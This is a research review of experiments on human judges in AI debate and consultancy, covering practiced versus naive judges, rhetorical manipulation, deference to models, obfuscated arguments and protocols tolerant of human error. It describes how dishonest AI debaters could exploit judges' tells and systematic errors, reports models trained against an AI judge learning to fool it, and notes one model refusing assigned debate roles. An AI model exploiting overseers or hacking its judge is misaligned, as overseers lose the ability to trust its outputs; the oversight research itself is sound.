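The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, which used GPT-4 Turbo and fairly easy code, judges were right in eight debates and all ten consultancies. In the second, which used Claude 3 Opus and harder code, they were right in eight debates and nine consultancies. Judges were therefore right more often in consultancies, but the total difference was three verdicts, and both errors in the first pilot's debates concerned the same question.

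The researchers did not treat this as evidence against debate. They had meant to simulate an AI system that could exploit people who knew much less than it did, and a dishonest consultant that almost never fools anyone simulates that poorly. The models argued badly for wrong answers. One consultant defended a wrong answer by appealing to the "metaphorical" meaning of the code, and another claimed that 14 is less than 5. On easy questions, Claude 3 Opus often refused to argue for the wrong answer or switched sides. On hard questions, the honest models also made many mistakes. The researchers dropped the project in that form.

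By the same reasoning, we can learn little about the judges from their high accuracy. Someone with no experience could have spotted that 14 is not less than 5. The judges' experience didn't help much where it might have made a difference. They rarely used the search engine, and some searched for the name of a single variable, which means nothing outside the program. One judge, who was admittedly unsure, accepted a consultant's answer as correct because the consultant gave the same evidence however the question was put, which a competent liar could also do.

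### Why there is little newer evidence

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given human judges of debate a comparable period of training. Most recent human experiments recruit people online for one or a few sessions. Carro and colleagues had each of their 507 participants judge one case. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used judges from the recruitment site Prolific, chosen for their views on COVID-19. Bridgers and colleagues came a little closer to training, though still far short of a week of supervised practice. Their participants, who rated the accuracy of AI-written sentences, first had to pass a comprehension quiz with immediate feedback, and they could take part more than once.

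Money and time are likely reasons. Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment spent over a thousand hours giving verdicts, which at $35 an hour comes to more than $35,000 in wages. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to go from pilots to final results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions the expense of human labels and uses AI judges in its experiments.

Julian Michael drew a different lesson in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that looked back on both large experiments. He said that models were not yet very good at judging or debating, so making debate work would probably take a lot of human feedback, with investment on the scale of what developers already put into training on human ratings. Models have improved greatly since then, which may weaken his case for so much human feedback, but also means that nobody knows how well a practiced human judge would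 do against current debaters.

### How much credit does practice deserve?

Practice by itself can't explain why debate beat consultancy, because the same pool of people judged both. But debate's advantage might still depend on the judges being practiced. A beginner might get lost in an exchange of quotations and do no better than with a single consultant. Neither large experiment can rule that out, because neither had beginners to compare.

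Comparing the two groups of practiced judges doesn't help much either. Those who were told the correct answer after every session reached 84% accuracy, while Khan and colleagues' judges, who were no longer told after the first week, reached 88%. This isn't evidence that feedback is useless, because Khan and colleagues had dropped their weaker judges and used only questions that every careful reader had called unambiguous. In the earlier experiment, faulty questions contributed to 13% of the wrong verdicts in human debates.

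Participants most clearly gained tactics that they could describe and teach to one another, such as how to question a consultant or which telltale signs to look for in GPT-4's responses. These tactics plausibly made them more accurate, especially in consultancy, but neither experiment measured by how much. The case for a lasting improvement in calibration is weaker, given how overconfident the student debaters remained.

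Practice under these rules also didn't test whether judges would place too much trust in a system that is usually right. Judges knew that a consultant would be wrong half the time, so they had good reason to be suspicious. A real overseer will usually face a system that is right far more often. *Confirmation bias* warns that even highly trained judges may assume a model is competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. Months of these consultancies may teach people to question an adviser they already distrust without preparing them to catch the rare mistakes of one they have come to rely on.

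*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study outside debate, shows how researchers could measure the value of feedback more directly. People looked at images of cells and estimated the probability that each was of a type called a blast. At first they saw the true answer after every judgment, and in the next phase they saw an AI system's prediction instead. This design separates the effect of true answers on learning from the effect of an AI's opinion, which is often all that an overseer will have. An oversight experiment could do the same with debates, and could also test the judges before their first session and again after the true answers stop.

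## What have experiments with naive judges found, and do the two sets of results conflict?

The two large experiments with practiced judges found that debate helped, while two earlier experiments with online workers found that it did not. The online workers had also practiced, so these results don't show that practice made the difference. The two experiments with naive judges date from 2026. Debate improved verdicts in one of them. In the other, verdicts were no better than chance, and rhetoric could sway them.

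The results from practiced and naive judges mostly agree on whether debate beats consultancy. The judges' accuracy differs greatly between the two sets, but so do the tasks, so the gap can't simply be attributed to practice.

### Two early failures

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Writers had up to 500 characters for each argument and could support it with up to three passages from the story. The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds with the full story (about 5,000 words) and any extra help their condition provided.

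For about half of the questions, most hurried readers had picked the wrong answer, and careful readers had also considered it the best decoy. Workers answered 68.0% of these questions correctly with the story alone, 73.3% with the writers' chosen passages added, and 71.7% with both the passages and the arguments added. The passages therefore improved accuracy, but adding the arguments didn't improve it further.

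These experienced workers had each completed at least 5,000 earlier tasks on the site and passed a reading test that more than a third of candidates failed. After every question, they learned whether they had been right. Among workers who answered at least 50 questions in one condition, accuracy rose by about four percentage points, mostly after the first 20 questions. The gain was similar with and without arguments, so the workers had probably become better at searching a story under time pressure rather than at weighing a debate.

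Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that rebuttals didn't help either. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, they added a second round in which new writers attacked the original arguments. They chose their judges even more carefully, hiring 32 freelancers from 144 applicants and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, saw their bonus after each question, and could decline to answer. On the questions they answered, they were right about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with arguments and rebuttals, which was not a statistically significant difference.

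Partway through, Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses to reward declining when unsure. Several judges had said they avoided declining because they disliked looking indecisive or thought the task was to pick an answer, so the researchers also told them that knowing when to decline was a key part of the job. After this, judges who saw arguments and rebuttals declined 22% of questions instead of 7%. Their wrong answers fell from about 21% of all questions to 13%, and their right answers fell from 72% to 65%. Arguments still made no difference to accuracy on the questions judges answered.

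A judge who never declines may therefore have misunderstood what the researchers want, and clearer instructions can fix some of that without months of practice.

### Same questions, opposite results

Michael and colleagues took questions from the same collection but found a ten-point benefit from debate between people. Feedback can't explain why only one study found a benefit, because judges in both received it. Some of the Mechanical Turk workers also judged more questions than the student debaters did, though they spent only about a minute on each.

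A more likely explanation is that the judges had different access to the story. Parrish and colleagues let their judges search it, and the judges could often find the answer without help. The judges in the later experiment never saw the story, so a good debater could help them much more.

The two groups of researchers also compared debate with different things. Both early experiments isolated the effect of the arguments by comparing judges who saw the arguments with judges who saw only the story and the passages that writers had picked to support each answer. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that matters, and an opponent is valuable largely because they can supply it. Both groups of judges in the early experiments already had such passages, so the comparison tested only whether the writers' arguments added anything further.

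The length of the debates probably matters less. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge was about equally accurate after one turn of debate and after two. The researchers also had the judge read separate consultants for each side who didn't reply to each other, which is close to the first design by Parrish and colleagues. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with a single consultant, 62.0% with two separate consultants, and 65.7% with a debate. More than half of debate's advantage therefore came from hearing both sides. People may not behave like this AI judge, but the result suggests that a lack of rebuttals wasn't the main reason for the first failure.

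The student debaters' judges could also ask questions and decide when to stop, while the judges in the early experiments read finished texts. Khan and colleagues' judges were no more accurate when they could ask questions, so this may not matter much either. The debaters' skill is harder to rule out as an explanation. The student debaters argued live against an opponent and learned from their losses, whereas the freelancers wrote a single reply to a stranger's argument. But Parrish and colleagues rated the quality of a sample of the freelancers' arguments, and the average was above 7 out of 10, so the writing was not obviously poor.

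### One debate per judge

Carro and colleagues came much closer to testing beginners. Each of their 507 participants took part in one session. A participant chose between a true and a false statement, gave a confidence rating, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Among the 92 people who did only this, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

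The two groups are hard to compare because they started with different scores. The debate group began almost nine points below 50%, so it could have gained that much by guessing at random. The final score of 57.6% among 92 people is also not clearly better than chance.

The rest of the experiment makes the result more convincing. Another 232 participants read a debate and answered again in the same way before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. Across all 324 participants, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after the debate. Fifty-eight people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 25 switched the other way. Chance would rarely produce a split this uneven, so reading a debate seems to help people who have never judged one.

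Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale but did not make them more accurate. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

Combining verdicts produced the highest accuracy. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three, so that the members of each group had read debates on the same question, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%, a difference of only two groups.

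Arithmetic predicts most of this gain, because the majority of three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time will be right about 65% of the time. People who discussed the question in small groups did no better than that. Their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63% while their confidence kept rising.

### A handful of debates per judge

The 68 judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* fall between naive and practiced. On average, they judged about nine debates and seven consultancies, spending roughly 11 minutes on each. They assessed factual claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views on the disease, and half were skeptical. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued and answered the judges' questions between rounds.

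Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while in consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The consultant was especially harmful when it argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49% of 140 such sessions.

Debate's lead over consultancy was about 15 points for judges with mainstream views, but less than five points, and not statistically significant, for skeptics. Both groups were similarly inexperienced, so a researcher who recruited only one would have estimated debate's benefit quite differently depending on which group it was.

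The judges were overconfident under both protocols, but more so in consultancy. Overconfidence raises the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a judge reports and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 in debate and 0.335 in consultancy. Always reporting 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than their consultancy score.

### How rhetoric moved the verdicts

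Unlike any of these experiments, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gave one debater a rhetorical advantage. The debates were about four short detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges, who never saw the story, read six turns of debate and decided who was guilty.

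In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The rewritten side might use far more words than it needed, sound like a lawyer or a forensic expert, rely on a logical fallacy, or keep returning to facts from its opening statement so that they framed everything else. The manipulation sometimes supported the true accusation and sometimes the false one, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of the truth.

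The analysis covered verdicts from 369 people, each of whom did one practice round with feedback and then judged a single debate. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the manipulation favored that speaker and 49.7% of the time when it favored the second. Half of that difference, 8.6 points, is the average shift toward the favored side. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. The estimates for the individual tricks ranged from about 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

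The 72 judges of the unmanipulated debates chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when that speaker used a rhetorical trick. This suggests that the rhetoric helped only the second speaker, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Liu and colleagues also used AI models to select the manipulated debates. They kept a debate only if the manipulation had moved at least one of six models toward the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of ordinary rhetoric. They also aren't an upper limit on what rhetoric could achieve, since nobody had trained the debaters against human verdicts.

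#### Noticing the trick

After giving their verdicts, 88 of the 297 judges of manipulated debates correctly identified the more biased side. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but they were only about as accurate (52% versus 51%).

This makes sense because the trick supported the true accusation about as often as the false one, so a judge who distrusted the manipulated side would sometimes reject a correct answer. It is also unclear whether noticing the trick protected anyone. Judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and having just rejected a side may have made them more inclined to call it biased. Nearly half of those who judged an unmanipulated debate also reported noticing bias.

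#### Experience that didn't help

In Liu and colleagues' study, people who reported more experience judging debates were not reliably more accurate, and neither were those who had taken part in debates. People who said they knew the particular bias in their debate followed the manipulated side just as often as people who did not. Those very familiar with detective stories did worse than those with little familiarity (42% against 58%). However, this difference was close to the threshold for significance and could easily be due to chance, since the researchers checked several kinds of experience.

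This is only weak evidence against the idea that experienced judges are safer. People reported their own experience, and judging a school debating contest is very different from judging dozens of AI debates and learning the right answer each time.

Some of the judges' written explanations contain the kind of error that training might remove. In 46 of 242 explanations, judges looked for clues that were not in the story, as though their job were to solve the mystery independently. But this mistake was not clearly linked to wrong answers.

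#### Near-chance accuracy

The judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, and they did no better in the debates without manipulation. This may not mean that debate failed, because Liu and colleagues made the questions hard by pairing each culprit with the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most strongly believed to be guilty. They also didn't test how people would have done without a debate or with a single consultant, so the judges might have done even worse without any help.

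Accuracy was 63% when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but their design can't establish that because the order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the stories where the accuser spoke first may have been easier for people. Six AI models that judged the same unmanipulated debates did no better on those stories, which gives some support to Liu and colleagues' explanation. With only four stories, though, either explanation could be right.

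The judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half of the time. But in Carro and colleagues' experiment, participants who had read a debate and reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A developer who relied only on confident verdicts from naive judges would therefore do badly on the first task and well on the second.

### Comparing the studies

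The table sets these experiments beside the two with practiced judges. The percentages are the judges' final accuracy.

| Study | Judges | Practice | Task | Who argued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 screened online workers | Often dozens of questions, with feedback | Questions about a story they could search for 90 seconds | Freelance writers | No gain from arguments |
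| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 freelancers, the best half of 32 | A pilot, then feedback after each question | Questions about a story they could search for up to five minutes | Freelance writers | No gain from arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly student debaters | About 22 sessions each, with feedback | Questions about a hidden story | People | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
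| Khan and colleagues | 21 selected workers | Two weeks, then over a hundred judgments | Questions about a hidden story | AI models | Debate 88%, consultancy 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68 people chosen for their views | About nine debates and seven consultancies | Claims about COVID-19 | GPT-4o | Debate 70%, consultancy 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 online participants | None | Statements about unfamiliar science | Claude Opus 4.5 | Debate 58%, consultancy 49% |
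| Liu and colleagues | 369 online participants | One practice round | Detective stories | AI models, often with rhetorical tricks | 52% overall, with an 8.6-point shift toward the manipulated side |

Four of these studies compared debate with consultancy, and debate came out nine or ten points ahead in each, whether the judges had practiced for months or not at all. So beginners don't usually seem to get lost in an exchange between two skilled debaters.

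The two sets of results probably agree more closely than the evidence warrants. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, a final gap of nine points between groups of 92 and 80 people would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two protocols were equally good. And the practiced judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues did no better with debate when GPT-4 did the arguing, so practiced judges don't always show the gap.

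Accuracy differs much more. Practiced judges were right in 84% to 88% of debates about hidden stories, while judges with little or no practice were right in 52% to 70% of debates about other subjects. Practice may explain some of this gap, but at least two other differences between the experiments also widen it.

One difference is the quality of the evidence. In the story experiments, the interface marked real quotations, so judges knew that part of what each debater wrote was genuine. Carro and colleagues' judges had no such guarantee and had to decide whether to believe the debaters' claims about the world.

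The judges' earlier beliefs matter too. Hardly anyone has an opinion about an obscure science-fiction story before the debate starts, but people do have opinions about vaccines or nuclear fusion. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 45 of the 92 people in the main debate group began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 20% to 44%, and raised the accuracy of those who began with a true belief from 62% to 70%.

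The AI debaters also became more capable between the GPT-4 generation and Claude Opus 4.5. A stronger debater can be better at both explaining the truth and defending a falsehood, so this change could raise or lower judges' accuracy.

Experienced judges can also be swayed by rhetoric. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, experienced workers were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, and about four points more likely for each extra supporting passage. Length was not a useful clue, because arguments for true answers were no longer than arguments for false ones. The workers favored longer arguments even though they learned after every question whether they had been right. The analysis didn't separate their early verdicts from their later ones, so the habit may have weakened with practice, but it had not disappeared.

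None of the experiments in the table assigned practice at random. The closest evidence of its effect is how much individual judges improved over time, which was about four points for the Mechanical Turk workers and no more than about two for Khan and colleagues' judges after their first two weeks. Both gains are small compared with the differences between studies. However, both groups had passed a screening test or had some training before the measurements began, and the Mechanical Turk figure covers only workers who stayed for at least 50 questions. Complete beginners might improve much more in their first few sessions, when they have the most to learn.

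## How could practice on checkable tasks build skills that later fail?

Judges can get feedback only on questions whose answers somebody knows, and people can settle most of these in other ways, such as by reading the whole story or asking a specialist. Over many sessions, judges will tend to learn whatever cues predict the recorded answer, even if they have nothing to do with weighing arguments. When the same people judge a superhuman system, some of these cues will be missing and others may mislead them. Judges could therefore improve at the practice tasks for months and still become worse at judging superhuman systems.

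The claim that known answers exist only for tractable questions is weaker now that computers can check proofs no unaided person could follow. Experimenters could let judges practice on arguments about mathematics far beyond them, but few other subjects have such a checker. The claim that the clues judges learn in practice will fail later is a prediction, and nobody seems to have trained judges against one generation of AI debaters and then tested them against a much stronger one. The prediction is reasonable, though, because psychologists who study expertise trust experience mainly where the clues stay reliable, and a debater that adapts can change them.

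### Learning how the questions came about

Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the question writers had marked as correct. This was reasonable, because the feedback reported that answer. But a judge who learns, for example, that these writers like ironic endings will become more accurate without becoming better at supervising an AI system.

Judges could also learn patterns that come from how researchers select questions. Michael and colleagues used only questions that most hurried readers had answered wrongly. The answer that looks right at a glance is therefore wrong unusually often, and a judge who sees enough results could learn to distrust it. Liu and colleagues paired the culprit in each detective story with the most suspected innocent person, so a judge who practiced on many such stories could learn to doubt the obvious suspect. Many checkable tasks will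 have this bias because researchers need questions hard enough for a debate to help. Users' everyday questions aren't selected this way, and the obvious answer to them is usually right.

It is unclear how much this affected the story experiments. The student debaters' judges nearly always started close to 50%, so they did not rely on the wording alone, though they may have used it later to choose between two plausible readings. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so the wording does seem to contain some clues. Researchers could test for this skill by asking judges to answer without a debate, before and after practice.

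### When a tell stops working

Practice can also teach judges to recognize a liar's tells. In Michael and colleagues' debates, dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the interface showed the judge the latest speeches only after both debaters had submitted theirs. Experimenters can hide only the tells they know about, and feedback may help judges find others.

Some invented numbers show how much a tell could matter. Suppose that in 60% of debates, one side admits to a small mistake, and that with present-day debaters this side is honest 90% of the time. A practiced judge has noticed the pattern and always follows it. In the other 40% of debates, the judge weighs the arguments and is right 70% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy is

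0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82

or 82%. A naive judge who hasn't noticed the pattern is right 65% of the time, so practice appears to be worth 17 points.

Now suppose a stronger system trains against judges like this one. Admitting a harmless mistake wins debates, so the dishonest side learns to do it, while the honest side often has nothing to admit. If the side that admits a mistake is then honest only 30% of the time, the practiced judge's accuracy falls to 46%.

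| How often the tell points to the honest side | Practiced judge | Naive judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 65% |
| 62% | 65% | 65% |
| 50% | 58% | 65% |
| 30% | 46% | 65% |

The practiced judge loses its advantage once the tell is right less than about 62% of the time, so the tell can do harm without reversing. If the tell became pure noise, the practiced judge would be seven points behind the naive one, despite being better at weighing arguments. A debater can also choose how often to display the tell. At 30% reliability, displaying it in one debate in eight would be enough to cancel the practiced judge's lead.

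The judge's confidence would be wrong too. Suppose a judge has learned to report 90% whenever the tell appears. If the tell were right 90% of the time, the judge would average about −0.47 in those debates under the student debaters' scoring rule. If the tell were right only 30% of the time, the average would be about −2.37, well below the −1 that anyone can get by always reporting 50%. After deployment, nobody would show the judge these scores.

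The example assumes that the practiced judge follows the tell blindly and that the stronger system leaves the naive judge's accuracy unchanged. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. But an ordinary experiment with present-day debaters would record only the 82%, so it couldn't distinguish the practiced judge from one who reached it by reasoning.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

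A judge can also do well by answering from their own knowledge when they can and accepting the AI's answer otherwise. This strategy may explain part of an influential early result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered hard four-choice questions with the help of an AI assistant that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The other set had a limit of five minutes per question and came from the collection of story questions that Michael and colleagues later used. Participants could question the assistant however they liked, and they saw the correct answer after each question.

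| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people and a model did better together than either did alone. The results came from only four people on each task. The researchers left out a fifth person from each group who had beaten the model unaided, since such people weren't suitable stand-ins for someone overseeing a more capable system.

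Participants' accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work with the model, so feedback seems to have helped very little. But they did come to trust the model's facts and to distrust its long chains of reasoning, especially its arithmetic. These habits suited a model from 2022, but a judge who kept them could reject sound arguments from a later model that reasons much better.

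Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that revealing the answers removed one of the main difficulties of real oversight, working out for oneself when a method is reliable enough to use. For later experiments, they planned to let participants practice on a different task from the one being tested.

#### What the transcripts suggest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, participants who questioned the model more did worse, though the opposite might be expected if skillful questioning had produced the gains. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

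This doesn't show that asking questions did any harm, because people probably ask more when a question is hard. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57% alone, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they gave those answers and copied the model on the rest, where it was right 57% of the time (its accuracy when asked directly), they would score about 76%, close to the actual 75%. It is generous to assume that the model did as well on the questions people didn't know as on the others, but the calculation shows that people could get this result without any skill at catching the model's mistakes.

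The story questions are better evidence that participants were really checking, since they could hardly have known the answers in advance. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants reported asking the model for quotations and looking them up in the story.

Judges who answer what they know and defer to the model on the rest catch none of its errors on the questions where they need help, yet their accuracy can look like excellent oversight. If the model were right 95% of the time, judges who knew 43% of the answers would be right 97% of the time (43% plus 95% of the remaining 57%).

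Feedback could reinforce a judge's habit of deferring to the system. If the system is usually right when the judge is unsure, a judge who wants a good score will learn to agree with it. Practice in debate or standard consultancy shouldn't teach this, because deferring doesn't improve the judge's score there. The risk arises when a system gives the answer it would normally give, as most systems do in ordinary use.

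#### Research that increased misplaced trust

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the AI gave its own answer and was right on 75% of the questions. In the first, 192 online participants answered hard two-choice questions after talking to a model. They were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by copying the model's answers. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy. An extended version of *Confirmation bias* reports that reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

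The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Half of the freelancers also received AI-written questions to guide their research.

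The guided group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer, though each person had spent roughly 16 hours on research. Participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose more for right answers, so the research did carry some information. Many took finding no contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant, who couldn't settle a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The guidance was also mediocre. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, domain experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

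This experiment didn't measure whether trust changed over the weeks, so it can't show how practice affected trust. It does show how hard it is to do better than deferring to a system that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight procedure had done better than people advised by a leading model that chose which answer to defend.

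### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Some failures would be hard to prevent through practice because judges would have nothing to learn from. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described one in 2020, the obfuscated argument, after experiments at OpenAI in which people debated hard questions. A dishonest debater can make a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake.

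Suppose a false answer rests on an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, there is a 1% chance of hitting the flaw. If the judge examines ten steps at random, there is a 90% chance that all ten are sound. Asking "Which step is wrong?" works well in a debate about a short story, where the honest debater can usually point to a passage. In this debate the honest debater can't answer, so a practiced judge who relied on that question would rule for the liar.

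Rejecting every long argument that people can't check, the opposite rule, is no better, because a judge would also reject true answers that depend on such arguments.

Feedback might not help, even if experimenters included many of these debates. The judge would learn which long arguments had been sound, but the transcripts might contain nothing that distinguished them from the unsound ones. In a list of open problems, UK AISI cites the OpenAI experiments as an example of how studies with people can expose flaws in a debate protocol, since malicious human debaters could win through ambiguous language or obfuscation. *Writeup* (2020), an earlier account of the OpenAI project, argues that if a mechanism can't get human experts to help non-experts, it will probably be hard to train superhuman systems on open-ended tasks too.

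Changing the rules of debate may work better than training the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the exact flaw. They prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the conclusion doesn't depend on very small differences in those estimates.

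### Debaters that train against the judge

Obfuscation could defeat even a judge who reasons well. In judge hacking, debaters learn to win by exploiting the judge's own mistakes. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win a recursive debate. In these debates, the two sides keep splitting a question into smaller ones until they reach one a person can judge directly.

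Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because they persist however often someone asks the question, whereas random errors tend to cancel out when several people answer it. Suppose a judge is right on 99% of questions but always wrong on the remaining 1%. If a debater can steer the argument toward that 1%, the judge's average accuracy offers little protection. Carro and colleagues recognize this limit in their own experiment. Their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results measure judges' average performance, not how they would do on the worst claims a debater could find.

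Judges usually practice against opponents who have had little chance to study them. The student debaters saw their judges' probabilities and could adapt to them, but only over a few months. Developers can train an AI debater over a vast number of rounds.

There is already evidence of this with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which models trained on an AI judge's verdicts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who worked on the experiments, report that a model trained against a judge alone learned to fool it into giving high scores. Adding an opponent reduced this, but the opponent could hack the judge too. The researchers now consider hacking "the default outcome" of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words per turn prevented it, but they could also stop an honest critic from explaining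 a subtle error. People may have different weaknesses from an AI judge, and the researchers caution that their set-up differs in important ways from people overseeing superhuman AI.

One possible defense is a jury whose members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of seven AI judges that discussed a debate. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% when the judges were diverse, and fell from 51% to 48% when all seven were copies of the same model, though that drop could be due to chance. The diverse judges differed in both their underlying model and the persona they had to adopt, so it is unclear which difference helped. If people are similar in this respect, training a whole team on the same questions might make each member more accurate but their remaining errors more alike.

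### Would real overseers have the same weakness?

Future overseers will also have to learn from questions with known answers, because nobody can correct them on the others. If practice on checkable tasks creates blind spots, the overseers will have them too. A practiced judge may therefore be a more faithful stand-in than a naive one, who has never learned to rely on tells and would make the problem look smaller than it is.

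This is a good reason to use practiced judges as participants, but it doesn't make their accuracy a good forecast. An experiment reveals the weakness only if some opponent exploits it. In the example with the tell, the judge and the overseer could have the same habit, yet the judge would score 82% in the experiment and the overseer would score 46%. The forecast also depends on the two sharing that habit, and months of debates about science fiction may leave a judge with different blind spots from those of someone who trained on computer code.

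Better practice could prevent some of this. Experimenters can plant errors, as Apollo Research did with its artificial attacks on Anthropic's automated check, and they can vary the opponents. Suppose the judge in the example practiced equally against two groups of debaters, and the tell was right 90% of the time with one group and 30% with the other. The tell would be right 60% of the time overall. If the judge could be right 70% of the time against either group by weighing the arguments, it would learn from feedback to ignore the tell.

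That judge would be right 70% of the time against either kind of debater. Against the stronger system, this is 24 points better than the tell-follower, but against present-day debaters it is 12 points worse. A researcher who tested only with present-day debaters would conclude that the varied training had failed.

People can plant only the kinds of errors they think of. Voudouris and colleagues observe that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways. Practice on planted errors may not prepare judges for these failures.

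Some useful habits don't depend on the opponent's weaknesses. Michael and colleagues found that in 33% of the wrong verdicts in the experiment with student debaters, the judge had ended the session after one round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so nobody could respond to the judge's final reasoning. Learning to wait for that response should help against almost any debater. Khan and colleagues' judges got feedback only on easy questions but later did well on hard ones, so at least some skills survive a moderate increase in difficulty.

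Naive judges have exploitable habits too. The rhetorical tricks that Liu and colleagues tested moved one-time judges 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side. If a system used such tricks only for false answers, and they reduced the naive judge's accuracy in the example by the same amount, it would fall from 65% to about 56%. The practiced judge would then be more accurate as long as the tell was right more than about 47% of the time. Developers have also trained models on the preferences of ordinary raters for years, so AI systems may already be better at exploiting a beginner's habits than those of a small group of specialists.

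### Protocols that allow for human error

In UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving looks for debate protocols that would still be safe if training didn't remove every systematic human error. He assumes that people wrongly answer at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

His proposed protocol has two debaters. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may replace the human answers to some questions with any answers he likes, as long as those questions make up no more than a fraction ε of the distribution. If ε is 1%, he could overturn the answers to 100 out of 10,000 equally likely questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives the worst set of errors Bob could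 choose. An argument that depends on a single human judgment would fail if Bob could overturn that judgment, but one with several independent lines of support might survive.

This means researchers only have to show that the errors left after practice are rare enough, not that practice has removed every blind spot. But how rare those errors are depends on the questions. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the ones that trained debaters would put to them. Debaters could concentrate on strange questions that almost never come up otherwise, so a judge could be wrong on less than 1% of ordinary questions and on most of the questions in an actual debate. Good results on a checkable task therefore wouldn't establish the bound on errors that the protocol needs.

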